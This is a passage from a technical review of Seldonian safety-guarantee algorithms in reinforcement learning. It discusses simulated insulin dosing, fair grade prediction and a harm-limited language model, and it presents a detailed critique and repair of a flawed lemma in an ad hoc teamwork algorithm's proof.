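Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, applied the same bounds to real records from two banks' websites. Each bank had shown randomly chosen offers to some of its visitors, which produced about 20,000 interactions at one bank and 250,000 at the other. Theocharous and colleagues trained two policies on the other visitors' records, one to get a click on the current visit and one to get the most clicks per visitor over time,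 and evaluated both on the random offers. The first policy had the better lower bound on clicks per visit, and the second had the better one on clicks per visitor. The experiment could not measure a failure rate, because a policy's true score cannot be known from records that it did not generate.

The bounds also assume that future visitors will behave like past ones. This was true by construction in the advertising simulators, but Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, call this kind of assumption "typically false", particularly for digital marketing.

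### Insulin dosing

For their 2019 insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials and included a comparison algorithm with no safety test. A person with type 1 diabetes often injects insulin before each meal. Too little leaves blood sugar high, which does long-term damage, and too much can make it dangerously low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. The dosing policy was a simple formula:

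$$\text{injection} = \frac{\text{blood sugar} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrates in the meal}}{CR}$$

A doctor has to tune CF and CR for each person. Suppose the target blood sugar is 108 mg/dL, as in the experiment, the reading is 158 mg/dL, and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, the formula gives 4 + 6 = 10 units of insulin. With CF = 10 and CR = 8.5, it gives about 12. For the simulated patient, the first pair of settings was close to the best possible, while the second often caused dangerously low blood sugar.

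That patient was one of the adults in T1DMS, a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in the early testing of diabetes treatments. The patient ate three meals of random size at random times each day. Each day was one episode, and the simulator recorded blood sugar every minute. Thomas and colleagues imagined a doctor who, unsure of the right settings, allowed any CR from 8.5 to 11 and any CF from 10 to 15. The system drew a new pair of values from these ranges each day.

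If g is the blood sugar reading at minute t, the return for the day was

$$r = -\frac{1}{1441}\sum_{t=0}^{1440} w_t\,(g_t - 108)^2, \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} 1/1623 & \text{if } g_t < 108 \\ 1/3246 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A reading below the target received twice the penalty of one equally far above it. The constraint used the same penalty but counted only readings below 108. A new range of settings had to do no worse on this measure than the doctor's range, with δ = 0.05.

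Both algorithms chose among the same 27 smaller ranges, each covering a quarter of the doctor's range. The baseline picked the one with the highest estimated return. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm did the same, but only among the ranges that passed its safety test. The amount of data varied from 5 days to a year.

| | Baseline | Quasi-Seldonian |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a new range | Always | Sometimes after one month, frequently after about 75 days, always after about five months |
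| Makes low blood sugar more common | Often with little data, in under 5% of trials after about 75 days | Never in 200 trials |

(Thomas and colleagues give the five months as roughly 180 days, which is closer to six.)

The safety test caused little unnecessary delay here, because the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently at about the point where the baseline became safe. Its advantage therefore lay almost entirely in the first 75 days, when it usually left the doctor's range unchanged. But someone using the baseline could not have known that 75 days were enough for this patient.

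The limit allowed failures in 5% of trials, but the test is much stricter than that. It splits δ among 28 bounds and compares a new range's lower bound with the upper bound for the doctor's range. If a new range is exactly as good as the doctor's, the daily scores have the same spread in both, and the averages are normally distributed, the new range's chance of passing with many days of data is about one in four million. A test this strict normally delays the first solution, but the delay was short here, presumably because some settings were much better than the doctor's range.

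The algorithms also used a model of a similar patient, which reduced the variance of their estimates much as the model in a doubly robust estimator does. Choosing treatment from this model alone would have been unsafe, because the settings that looked best in it caused frequent episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. Without the model, the results were slightly weaker, and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm failed in some trials, though well under 5%.

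Because the algorithm is only quasi-Seldonian, these results have no exact guarantee. Thomas and colleagues chose Student's t-test because their earlier algorithms with true guarantees often needed a lot of data. The t-test suits the constraint fairly well, since every reading below 108 counts and the scores vary from day to day. They also tried a constraint on the time spent at or below 70 mg/dL, which was only about 15 minutes a day under the doctor's range. The algorithm then needed more data, probably because that measure is zero much more often, but its failure rate over 32 trials stayed below 5%.

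Another constraint limited the time spent at or above 180 mg/dL. Thomas and colleagues had checked that each of the 27 ranges would either increase that time or lower the expected return. The algorithm returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials. The baseline still made high blood sugar more common after a year of data, even though its return penalised high readings. When a worse initial range caused too many lows and highs, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm reduced both. When Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiments on all ten adults in the simulator, the failure rate was well below 5% for every adult and every constraint.

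The baseline also had to stay within the doctor's range, and it often failed, so the range alone does not explain why the patient stayed safe.

### Grades of real students

Outside reinforcement learning, Thomas and colleagues could measure failure rates on real records, because a prediction, unlike a dosing policy, does not change the recorded outcome and the same records can therefore test any predictor. They used entrance exam scores and grades from the first three semesters for 43,303 students in Brazil. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two variants of their Seldonian algorithm kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95% probability. In a second test, the algorithms predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness and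 with 250 trials for each size of training set. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers consistently kept their failure rates below the 5% limit. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two existing fairness methods, often returned unfair classifiers when training data were scarce, even under definitions they were designed for. In some cases the Seldonian methods were less accurate or often found no solution, but with enough data they consistently returned fair classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives.

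### Limiting the harmfulness of a language model

Blood sugar and grades are measurements. There is no comparable instrument for the harmfulness of a language model's answers, so Chittepu and colleagues train a cost model, a second network that gives each answer a harmfulness score. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt in which one carries a label as the more harmful. Their safety test then computes an upper bound on

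$$\mathbf{E}[C(x, y)] - \tau$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the candidate's answer to it, C is the cost model's score and τ is the limit. The constraint therefore bounds the average score from this cost model, not the harm that people would suffer or even the harm that human judges would see in the answers.

The test needs no importance weights because the candidate can answer the held-out prompts directly. These answers harm nobody, since only the cost model scores them. This avoids the exponential growth in required data that makes long warehouse episodes hard to evaluate.

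Chittepu and colleagues trained three small language models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and compared their method with Safe RLHF, which has no final safety test. To measure the failure rate, they ran their method 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 training samples per run, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every run returned a model, and all 30 met the limit on a large held-out set. This is good evidence that their deliberately pessimistic training works, but much weaker evidence that the safety test does, because the test never had to reject a candidate. The runs also drew their data by resampling, so their data sets overlap more than 30 separately collected ones would.

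A second experiment used one of the larger models, 72,000 training samples and 4,000 samples for the safety test. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. The experiment had only one run per limit, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge is too few to establish a failure rate.

It is also hard to say what a limit of zero means. The cost model learns only from the difference between the scores of two answers:

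$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ is more harmful than } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2))}}$$

Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the cost model fits the comparisons as well as before. But a language model whose average score was −3 now has an average of 2 and fails the test. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that push the scores of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, which helps make zero the dividing line. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out.

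The scores can also be wrong for the answers that matter most. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* explains that a learned reward that fits its training data well is reliable only for the kinds of behaviour those data cover. Training a policy to score well under the learned reward can move it towards other behaviour, where the reward may be very inaccurate. The same applies to a learned cost. More held-out prompts would tighten the bound on the average score but would not correct this error, because the same cost model scores every answer.

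As a check, Chittepu and colleagues had another judge, GPT-4, compare their model's answers with Safe RLHF's on 100 new prompts. GPT-4 preferred their model's answer for harmlessness 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. This difference is of borderline statistical significance, and the comparison cannot show whether either model is within an absolute limit.

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on average cost can allow harmful answers. If 99 answers score −1 and one very harmful answer scores 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method penalises violations on each prompt, so good answers to some prompts cannot make up for a bad answer to another.

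### Improving a policy from human preferences

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents POSTPI, an algorithm that uses a set of human preferences and never observes the true reward function. The user picks an initial policy and δ. The probability that POSTPI returns a policy that performs worse than the initial one under the true reward function is at most δ.

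This guarantee is more ambitious than a limit on a cost model's average score, because it would count as a failure if a learned reward model overrated a bad policy and the algorithm returned it. But basing such a guarantee on preferences requires assuming that people's choices depend on the true reward in some known way. If people consistently preferred robots that look busy to robots that deliver packages, collecting more preferences would not show which robot delivers more.

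The guarantee also covers improvement over the initial policy, not absolute safety. A policy with more collisions than the initial one may be acceptable if the extra deliveries outweigh the extra collisions in the true reward. A user who wants to limit collisions separately needs to add a constraint on them.

Tse and colleagues tested POSTPI on Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated tasks, and report that it reliably satisfied its guarantee. Simulation suits this test because researchers can hide the true reward from the algorithm and still use that reward to check the result.

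### From simulation to real use

The advertising work came closest to a working product. According to Thomas and colleagues, about 70% of the dollars spent on the web in 2015 passed through one of Adobe's products. But in their first advertising paper, deploying the new policy means running it in the simulator. Theocharous and colleagues report results only on past records.

Thomas and colleagues warn against using their insulin algorithm on patients as it stands, and recommend more realistic simulations first. A clinical version would probably need a better dosing formula that accounts for physical activity and insulin still active from earlier injections. Insulin systems based on conventional control methods, such as the Medtronic 670G, are already in clinical use. Thomas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning has lagged behind partly because its algorithms lacked meaningful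 safety guarantees.

With enough trials, simulation can show whether the failure rate on a given problem is within its limit. Assuming independent trials, the table gives the highest true failure rate at which there is at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Experiment | Trials, all without failure | Allowed failure rate | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, incremental version | 10 | 5% | 26% |
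| Small grid, incremental version | 100 | 5% | 3.0% |
| Insulin, main experiment | 200 | 5% | 1.5% |
| Language model | 30 | 10% | 9.5% |

The grid and insulin results are well within their limits. The language model result is barely within its limit, and its runs were not fully independent. The advertising result is consistent with a failure rate five times the limit.

These figures apply only to the simulated problems. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm can pass 200 trials on one problem and fail on another where the danger is rarer. In the earlier example with ten crossings, a policy that crashed in a third of its episodes could easily pass the t-test, because the recorded data usually contained no crash. An experiment on a milder problem would not reveal this weakness.

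A simulator also cannot test the assumptions built into it. The simulated patient's body follows the same rules in the fifth month as in the first, so the recorded days are a fair guide to later ones. A real patient may take up running and need less insulin, and settings that were safe in the recorded months could then cause dangerously low blood sugar. To simulate this, someone would have to decide in advance how the patient might change. Without such a simulation, the doctor would have to keep measuring the patient's blood sugar after the new settings go into use.

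## The ad hoc teamwork algorithm and its proof

The algorithm of Zorzi and colleagues uses a short-list design. It tests every candidate policy on the same recorded episodes and returns the best of those that pass. Its new feature is using knowledge about teammates to help estimate how each candidate would score. Most of the mathematics carries over from the single-robot case. However, one lemma in the published proof is false, and the guarantee for the main version of the algorithm depends on it.

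### What the owner has to supply

| Input | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Recorded episodes, each with its behaviour policy | Logs of past shifts, with the action probabilities the robot was using |
| The reward function | 1 for each package delivered |
| Candidate policies | A few driving programs, perhaps trained in a simulator |
| The number of teammates and a list of possible types, each with its policy | "Conservative" and "reckless", written out as action probabilities |
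| Desirability scores h, each with a threshold d and a failure limit δ | A score for avoiding collisions |
| A split ratio λ | How to divide the logs between fitting a model and testing the candidates |

Each step of a recorded episode contains the state, the actions of all the robots, the next state and the reward. The owner therefore has to observe the other robots' actions, but doesn't need to know why they chose them.

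The score at each step depends on the state and everyone's actions at that step, and a policy's score is the expected discounted sum of these scores over an episode. An owner who wants to score whole episodes, as in the earlier examples, can include in the state whether a collision has happened and award the point at the last step.

In the formal statement of the problem, every threshold is zero. But the proof assumes that scores are never negative, so every policy would meet that threshold. In their experiments, Zorzi and colleagues choose a threshold d that makes only some of the candidates acceptable.

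### How the teammates drop out of the importance weight

Let a_t be the action of the owner's robot at step t, and u_t the actions of all its teammates. The transition probabilities cancel from the importance weight as before, which leaves the probabilities of the whole team's actions:

$$\rho(H) = \prod_{t=0}^{L-1} \frac{\Pr(a_t, u_t \mid s_t, \pi_c)}{\Pr(a_t, u_t \mid s_t, \pi_b)}$$

The owner cannot calculate this ratio directly, because the other robots' action probabilities are unknown. Under the independence assumption, the robots choose their actions separately once the state is given, so each joint probability splits into two factors:

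$$\rho(H) = \prod_{t=0}^{L-1} \frac{\pi_c(a_t \mid s_t)\,\tau_c(u_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)\,\tau_b(u_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here τ_b is the teammates' joint policy during recording, and τ_c is their joint policy when the candidate is driving. The stationarity assumption is that the teammates' policy does not change, so τ_c = τ_b and the teammates' factors cancel:

$$\rho(H) = \prod_{t=0}^{L-1} \frac{\pi_c(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

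Suppose the behaviour policy goes at a crossing with probability 0.5, the candidate goes with probability 0.9, and a reckless colleague goes with probability 0.8. The chance that both robots go is 0.9 × 0.8 under the candidate and 0.5 × 0.8 under the behaviour policy. The colleague's probability cancels in the ratio, so the owner can calculate the ratio, 1.8, without knowing it.

For Zorzi and colleagues, independence means that a teammate's choice in a given state does not depend on the policy of the owner's robot. The last step also needs this assumption. Without it, teammates could respond differently to the new policy, so τ_c could differ from τ_b even if no time had passed. The true weight would then contain a factor τ_c/τ_b that the owner's calculation leaves out.

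The weight does not require the robots to choose separately, as long as the colleague's rule for reacting stays the same. Suppose the colleague sees the owner's robot start to move and reacts within the same step, going 30% of the time if the robot goes and 90% of the time if it waits. The chance that both go is then 0.9 × 0.3 under the candidate policy and 0.5 × 0.3 under the behaviour policy, so the ratio is still 1.8.

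The teammates can also be treated as part of the warehouse. In *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022) verified that importance sampling is unbiased using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their result covers agents that see only part of the state, so the hidden part can include a teammate's private plans.

### Where the teammate types come in

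Because the teammates' probabilities cancel, importance sampling has no use for a list of types. The weights are the same whether the colleagues are conservative or reckless. Zorzi and colleagues therefore use the types in the model inside the doubly robust estimator:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t\Big(\rho_{0:t}\big(h_t - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\big) + \rho_{0:t-1}\,\hat V(s_t)\Big)$$

Here h_t is the score at step t. The prediction Q̂ averages over what the teammates might do and then over which state might come next:

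$$\hat Q(s,a) = \sum_u \hat\tau(u \mid s) \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s, a, u)\,\big[h(s,a,u) + \gamma \hat V(s')\big]$$

V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the candidate's actions. The algorithm is given h, and estimates the teammates' policy τ̂ and the transition probabilities T̂ from part of the data. It estimates T̂ by counting how often each next state followed each combination of state and joint action.

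For each teammate, the algorithm picks the type with the highest log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the type gives to the teammate's recorded actions. Suppose a colleague slowed down at 70 of 100 recorded crossings. The conservative type slows down 90% of the time, so its log-likelihood is

$$70 \ln 0.9 + 30 \ln 0.1 \approx -76$$

The reckless type slows down 20% of the time and gets about −119, so the algorithm picks conservative. Conservative is the closest type on the list, though it is still the wrong description of a robot that slows down 70% of the time. The algorithm rules out any type that gives probability zero to a recorded action, so it is safer to write types that give every action a nonzero probability.

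If the type is wrong, Q̂ and V̂ are wrong too. As with any other bad model, the errors in the two terms cancel on average as long as the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the candidate might take, so the estimate is still unbiased.

Errors about types do cost precision. Consider an episode with a single crossing, where the robot scores 1 for getting across safely and 0 for waiting or colliding. It collides if it goes and its colleague doesn't slow down. With the same behaviour policy and candidate as before, which go 50% and 90% of the time, these are the standard deviations of a single episode's estimate:

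| Colleague | Candidate's true score | Model has the right type | Model has the wrong type | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Reckless | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

All the estimates average to the true score. With a conservative colleague, the owner needs 3.7 times as many episodes for the same precision if the model assumes the wrong type instead of the right one, which is still slightly better than using no model. With a reckless colleague, the wrong type is much worse than no model, and even the right type barely helps. The model removes only the variation caused by the robot's own choice of actions, and here most of the variation comes from whether the colleague slows down.

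Letting the model's prediction depend on what the colleague actually did would remove that luck too, but it could bias the estimate. In this example, the prediction would always match the observed score, so every estimate would equal V̂. That would be exactly right if the model had the colleague's true type. But if the colleague was reckless and the model had the conservative type, every episode would give an estimate of 0.81, when the true score is 0.18. Jiang and Li describe a similar variant for people who trust their model of the transitions, and prove a limit on its bias that grows with the model's error. Zorzi and colleagues avoid this bias by averaging over the teammates' actions before comparing the prediction with the data.

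The precondition about possible actions matters more for the doubly robust estimator than for importance sampling. If the behaviour policy never went at the crossing, importance sampling would estimate a score of 0, which is too low but safe. The doubly robust estimator would have no data to correct the model's prediction for going, so with the wrong type it would again give 0.81 for a candidate whose true score is 0.18.

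### The algorithm line by line

This is Algorithm 1 of Zorzi and colleagues, slightly condensed and with thresholds added:

```
INPUT  recorded episodes D and their behaviour policies,
       candidates 1 to ℓ, possible teammate types,
       number of teammates, split ratio λ,
       scores 1 to n with thresholds d[j] and failure limits δ[j]

 1  reliable ← empty set
 2  Split D into D_train and D_test, using λ.
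 3  Estimate the transition probabilities from D_train.
 4  For each teammate, pick the type that best fits D_train.
 5  For each candidate i:
 6     For each score j:
 7        Compute Q̂ and V̂ from the results of lines 3 and 4.
 8        For each episode in D_test, compute the doubly robust
             estimate and add a constant to make it non-negative.
 9        bound[i, j] ← lower bound on the candidate's score,
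             with confidence 1 − δ[j]/ℓ and the constant removed
10     If bound[i, j] ≥ d[j] for every j, add i to reliable.
11  If reliable is empty, return No Solution Found.
12  Estimate the return of every policy in reliable.
13  Return the policy with the highest estimated return.
```

Lines 1 and 2 create an empty set of approved policies and divide the data. The owner must list the candidate policies beforehand. The training episodes are used only to fit the model, whereas in the split-data design they determine which policies to consider.

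In lines 3 and 4, the algorithm learns about the warehouse and the other robots. It assigns each teammate one type for the whole record, even if the teammate drove differently on different days. The algorithm doesn't look for the worst case over the listed types, although Zorzi and colleagues describe their goal as a policy that is reliable whatever the other agents are doing. The bounds apply to the teammates in the recorded data, however they behaved, and don't automatically extend to other types on the list.

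Line 7 takes the most computation. The sum for Q̂ covers every combination of the teammates' actions, so three teammates with six actions each produce 216 terms for each state and action. Zorzi and colleagues call this exact calculation a possible bottleneck. They tried replacing it with neural networks and with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, but neither worked well. Many joint actions may never occur in the training data for a given state. The counting formula then divides zero by zero, and the programmer has to choose a default. As with a wrong type, a poor default makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them.

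Line 8 produces one estimate per test episode. The constant is needed only for the empirical Bernstein bound, and Lemma 1 is supposed to establish how large it must be.

Line 9 uses either the truncated empirical Bernstein bound or Student's t. Dividing δ by the number of candidates allows the algorithm to test them all on the same episodes. The paper's formula for the t bound contains what is probably a misprint. It has the standard deviation under the square root where the variance should be:

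$$\text{printed: } t\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{n}} \qquad \text{correct: } t\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance}}{n}}$$

The printed version gives too small a margin whenever the standard deviation is above 1, which is common with importance weights. At a standard deviation of 4, the margin is half the correct size.

In line 10, a candidate has to pass on every score. Lines 11 to 13 then return the passing policy with the highest estimated return, or No Solution Found if none passed. The return estimates may use importance sampling or the doubly robust estimator. They need no confidence bound, because an error can only lead to choosing a passing policy with a lower return.

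The algorithm returns only a policy, so the robot doesn't have the estimated types when it acts. It will hurry near conservative robots and hold back near reckless ones only if one of the owner's candidate policies already does this. PLASTIC, by contrast, keeps updating its beliefs about its teammates while it works with them.

### What the probability refers to

Zorzi and colleagues write their goal, with the threshold added, as

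$$\arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbf{E}[r(H) \mid \pi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(h(\pi) \ge d\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where h(π) is the true expected score of policy π. This puts the probability on a fixed policy, which, as explained earlier, leaves δ with no effect.

The formula makes sense if the policy is the one the algorithm returns:

$$\Pr\big(h(a(D)) \ge d\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The probability now covers everything that could have made the recorded data D different, including the teammates' random choices.

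The algorithm has this property if the lower bounds are valid. For any set of training episodes, the model and the chosen types are fixed, so the test episodes provide independent, unbiased estimates. The failure rate is then at most δ, by the earlier argument for short lists.

The guarantee does not cover the "argmax". The algorithm may miss the best acceptable candidate because it has too little evidence for that candidate or overestimates another candidate's return.

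### The error in Lemma 1

The truncated Bernstein bound requires estimates that are never negative. In their 2015 proof, Thomas and colleagues cap each estimate at its threshold and divide it by that threshold, which turns the estimates into numbers between 0 and 1. They then apply Maurer and Pontil's inequality, which holds only for numbers in that range. Doubly robust estimates can be negative, so Zorzi and colleagues shift them upward. According to their Lemma 1, it is enough to add

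$$L\,(R_{\max} + 2V_{\max})$$

where R_max is the highest possible score at one step and V_max is the highest possible total.

Each step contributes three terms to the estimate, which the proof bounds separately: the weighted score by R_max, and the weighted Q̂ and weighted V̂ each by V_max. These bounds rely on the false claim that cumulative importance weights always lie between 0 and 1. The average weight under the behaviour policy is exactly 1, so if no weight could exceed 1, all of them would equal 1 and the candidate would behave just like the behaviour policy.

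A single crossing is enough for a counterexample. Suppose the behaviour policy goes 10% of the time and the candidate goes 90% of the time. The model assumes that the colleague always slows down, so it predicts a score of 1 for going and 0 for waiting, and V̂ is 0.9. In one recorded episode the robot goes and collides, for a score of 0. The weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the estimate is

$$0.9 + 9 \times (0 - 1) = -8.1$$

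With L, R_max and V_max all equal to 1, the lemma's constant is 3. The shifted estimate is −5.1, so the bound does not apply. Limiting Q̂ and V̂ to the range of possible scores, as the proof requires, would not help, because both are already in that range.

The lemma's conclusion still holds for small changes in policy. If neither a step's score nor the total can exceed 1, the constant is large enough for any cumulative weight up to 3. For example, over ten crossings, a candidate could go 55% of the time where the behaviour policy went 50%. For larger changes, the proof does not show that the failure rate stays within δ.

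And the failure rate can in fact be far above δ. Take the colleague who slows down 70% of the time and whom the algorithm classifies as conservative. The candidate goes 90% of the time, so its true score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and it should fail a threshold of 0.65. Suppose the behaviour policy goes only 1% of the time. These are the possible estimates, before and after adding the constant of 3:

| Recorded episode | How often | Estimate | Shifted estimate |
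|---|---|---|---|
| The robot waits | 99% | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| It goes and the colleague slows down | 0.7% | 9.81 | 12.81 |
| It goes and they collide | 0.3% | −80.19 | −77.19 |

A natural truncation threshold is 4, which is the highest possible true score plus the constant. With 250 test episodes, there is a 47% chance that none contains a collision. If none does, the lower bound at δ = 0.05 is about 0.67, and the candidate passes. The true failure rate is therefore at least 47%, compared with a promised limit of 5%. A few thousand test episodes would fix the problem because they would almost certainly include collisions, but the bound is supposed to protect the owner from having too little data.

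This example combines three unfavourable conditions: a behaviour policy that rarely goes, a colleague who is not on the list, and a threshold just above the candidate's true score. It shows that the published constant can fail, but it isn't evidence that failures are common.

Yeager and colleagues hoped that checking proofs by computer would reveal assumptions people overlook. A proof assistant would have rejected the claim about the weights, but the result they checked is for importance sampling and does not cover this lemma.

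Zorzi and colleagues posted versions of the preprint in March and August 2025, and its record lists no later correction. The claim about the weights is the same in the preprint and the journal version. According to Reinforcement Learning Journal's *RLJ 2025* (2025), authors would be able to revise their papers after the conference in August 2025, but that page lists no correction to this paper either.

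### Repairing the constant

The repair is to include the largest possible weight. Scores, predictions and weights are never negative, so the subtracted Q̂ terms are the only ones that can make the estimate negative. If W_t is the largest possible cumulative weight through step t, those terms cannot add up to more than

$$C = V_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t\, W_t$$

Adding C therefore makes every estimate non-negative. In the counterexample, C is 9, which raises the estimate from −8.1 to 0.9. The owner knows both policies and can search for the state and action with the largest ratio, as Thomas and colleagues did for mountain car. Unless the owner can rule this out, they have to assume that this ratio could occur at every step.

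This restores the guarantee but can take an enormous amount of data. With importance sampling, truncation kept the margin small by cutting off a few huge estimates. Here the constant C raises every estimate, so the truncation threshold must be at least C + d. Otherwise, the bound could never reach d after C was subtracted, even for a perfect policy.

The table gives the number of test episodes needed for a margin of 0.1 at δ = 0.05. The figures are for episodes with no discounting, a score between 0 and 1 awarded at the last step, and a truncation threshold of 1 plus the constant. They leave out the part of the margin that depends on the spread of the estimates, so the real requirements are higher.

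| Crossings | Behaviour policy goes | Candidate goes | Constant: published | Constant: repaired | Episodes: published | Episodes: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 3 | 9 | 340 | 860 |
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 3 | 90 | 340 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 50% | 90% | 30 | 801 | 2,700 | 69,000 |
| 20 | 50% | 90% | 60 | 287,000 | 5,300 | 25 million |

The published constant grows in proportion to episode length, while the repaired one grows exponentially. One of Zorzi and colleagues' test environments has episodes of 200 steps. Even if the ratio at each step were capped at 1.2, the cumulative weight could reach about 7 × 10^15. The repair is useless in a task like this, but it is practical for short episodes or for candidates that rarely differ from the behaviour policy.

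A pessimistic model would avoid the constant altogether. The doubly robust estimate can also be written as

$$\hat V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t \rho_{0:t}\big(h_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

with V̂ set to zero after the last step. If Q̂ is the worst result that could follow an action, instead of the average, then the bracket is never negative and neither is the estimate. Truncation then works as well as it does with importance sampling. But this gives up much of the benefit of knowing the types. Even a conservative colleague sometimes fails to slow down, so the worst result of going at a crossing is a collision, and the model has to predict 0. It can only help in parts of the task where the outcome is more certain.

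The per-decision variant, which Zorzi and colleagues use as a baseline, does not need Lemma 1. Each of its estimates is a sum of weights multiplied by scores, so if the scores are non-negative, the estimates are too, and the truncated Bernstein bound applies without a constant. In the 250-episode example, a record without collisions would give an estimate of 0 for each episode in which the robot waited and 90 for each in which it crossed safely. Only about two of the 250 episodes would be safe crossings. The average might look good, but the estimates would vary too much for the candidate to pass the test. With truncation thresholds fixed in advance, this variant keeps its guarantee, but it usually needs more data to approve a good policy.

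The t-test version does not need the lemma either, because Student's t bound does not require non-negative estimates. However, it is only quasi-Seldonian, and it would fail in the same example. There is an 8% chance that all 250 recorded episodes show the robot waiting, in which case every estimate and the bound itself equal 0.81. As published, the doubly robust algorithm therefore has a proven limit on its failure rate only when the owner uses the Bernstein bound and the candidates stay close to the behaviour policy.

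## Experiments with the ad hoc teamwork algorithm

The published proof does not cover the doubly robust algorithm when a candidate policy differs a lot from the behaviour policy, so the case for using it there depends on experiments. Zorzi and colleagues ran three, all in simulated games where the returned policy would work with the same teammates as in the recorded data.

The experiments compare the algorithm, run with each of its bounds (empirical Bernstein and Student's t), with two baselines. The first baseline has no safety test and returns the candidate with the highest estimated return. The second keeps the safety test but uses per-decision importance sampling. The experiments leave out plain importance sampling because it did so badly in early tests.

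| | Chain World | Blackjack | Level-Based Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| State-action pairs | 20 | 8,192 | Over 31,000 |
| Steps per episode | 200 | Up to 10 | 25 |
| Score h | Agreement | Agreement | The return itself |
| Candidates | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Teammate types | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Behaviour policies | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Episodes recorded | 20 to 2,000 | 10 to 10,000 | 10 to 10,000 |
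| Runs per data size | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Failure limit δ | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Split ratio λ | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Each task used five data sizes. At each size, every behaviour policy had 20 runs in the first two tasks and 10 in the third.

### Chain World

Three agents start at one end of a chain of ten states, and at each step every agent picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, the team moves one state along and earns nothing. If all pick 1, it earns 10 points and goes back to the start. If they disagree, the team stays put and earns nothing. Reaching the far end takes nine moves and earns 100 points, after which the team goes back to the start. Zorzi and colleagues also made the moves slightly random.

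The score is 1 for each step on which all three agents agree and about 0.37 for each step on which they don't. A policy that earns more can agree less. Suppose each teammate picks 0 with probability 0.6, and ignore discounting and the random moves. An agent that picks 0 or 1 with equal probability agrees with both teammates on 26% of steps and earns about 1.1 points per step. An agent that always picks 1 agrees on only 16% of steps but earns 1.6 points. (Always picking 0 would be better on both counts, at 36% and 4 points, so the conflict depends on which candidates are on the list.)

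Zorzi and colleagues wrote five policies by hand. Two of these policies controlled the teammates, and all five were on the list of types. In each run, one of the five was the behaviour policy and the other four were the candidates. Only some of the candidates were acceptable under the threshold d.

The baseline without a safety test always returned a policy. Depending on the amount of data, between 10% and 25% of its policies were unacceptable, so it stayed within the 15% limit at some data sizes. The doubly robust algorithm never returned an unacceptable policy with either bound. With the Student's t bound, it returned a policy in about a quarter of runs when given only 20 episodes.

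Twenty episodes of 200 steps is surprisingly little data, since importance weights vary so much over long episodes. It was probably enough because the weights hardly mattered. If the behaviour policy picks 0 half the time and the candidate picks it 70% of the time, the cumulative weight in a typical recorded episode falls to about 0.01 after 50 steps and about 0.00000003 after 200. The doubly robust estimate is then the model's prediction plus corrections from the early steps. The model was probably good, because the task has only ten states and the teammates' true policies were on the list. If it had been bad, the corrections would have had to come mostly from rare episodes with huge weights, and 20 episodes would almost never include one.

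The Bernstein version is harder to explain. The text implies that it also returned policies in Chain World, though it needed more data than the t version. For 200-step episodes, the constant in Lemma 1 is at least 400 times the highest possible total score. Even with all 2,000 episodes in the test set, one term of the margin would then be about 1.9 times that highest score:

$$\frac{7 \times 400\,V_{\max} \times \ln(2/0.0375)}{3 \times 1999} \approx 1.9\,V_{\max}$$

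Here 0.0375 is the 15% limit divided among four candidates. A policy could pass only if its average estimate were far above any score it could really have. If the Bernstein version returned policies, it probably did not use the published constant in the way the theorem requires. Zorzi and colleagues do not report their truncation thresholds.

### Blackjack with a partner

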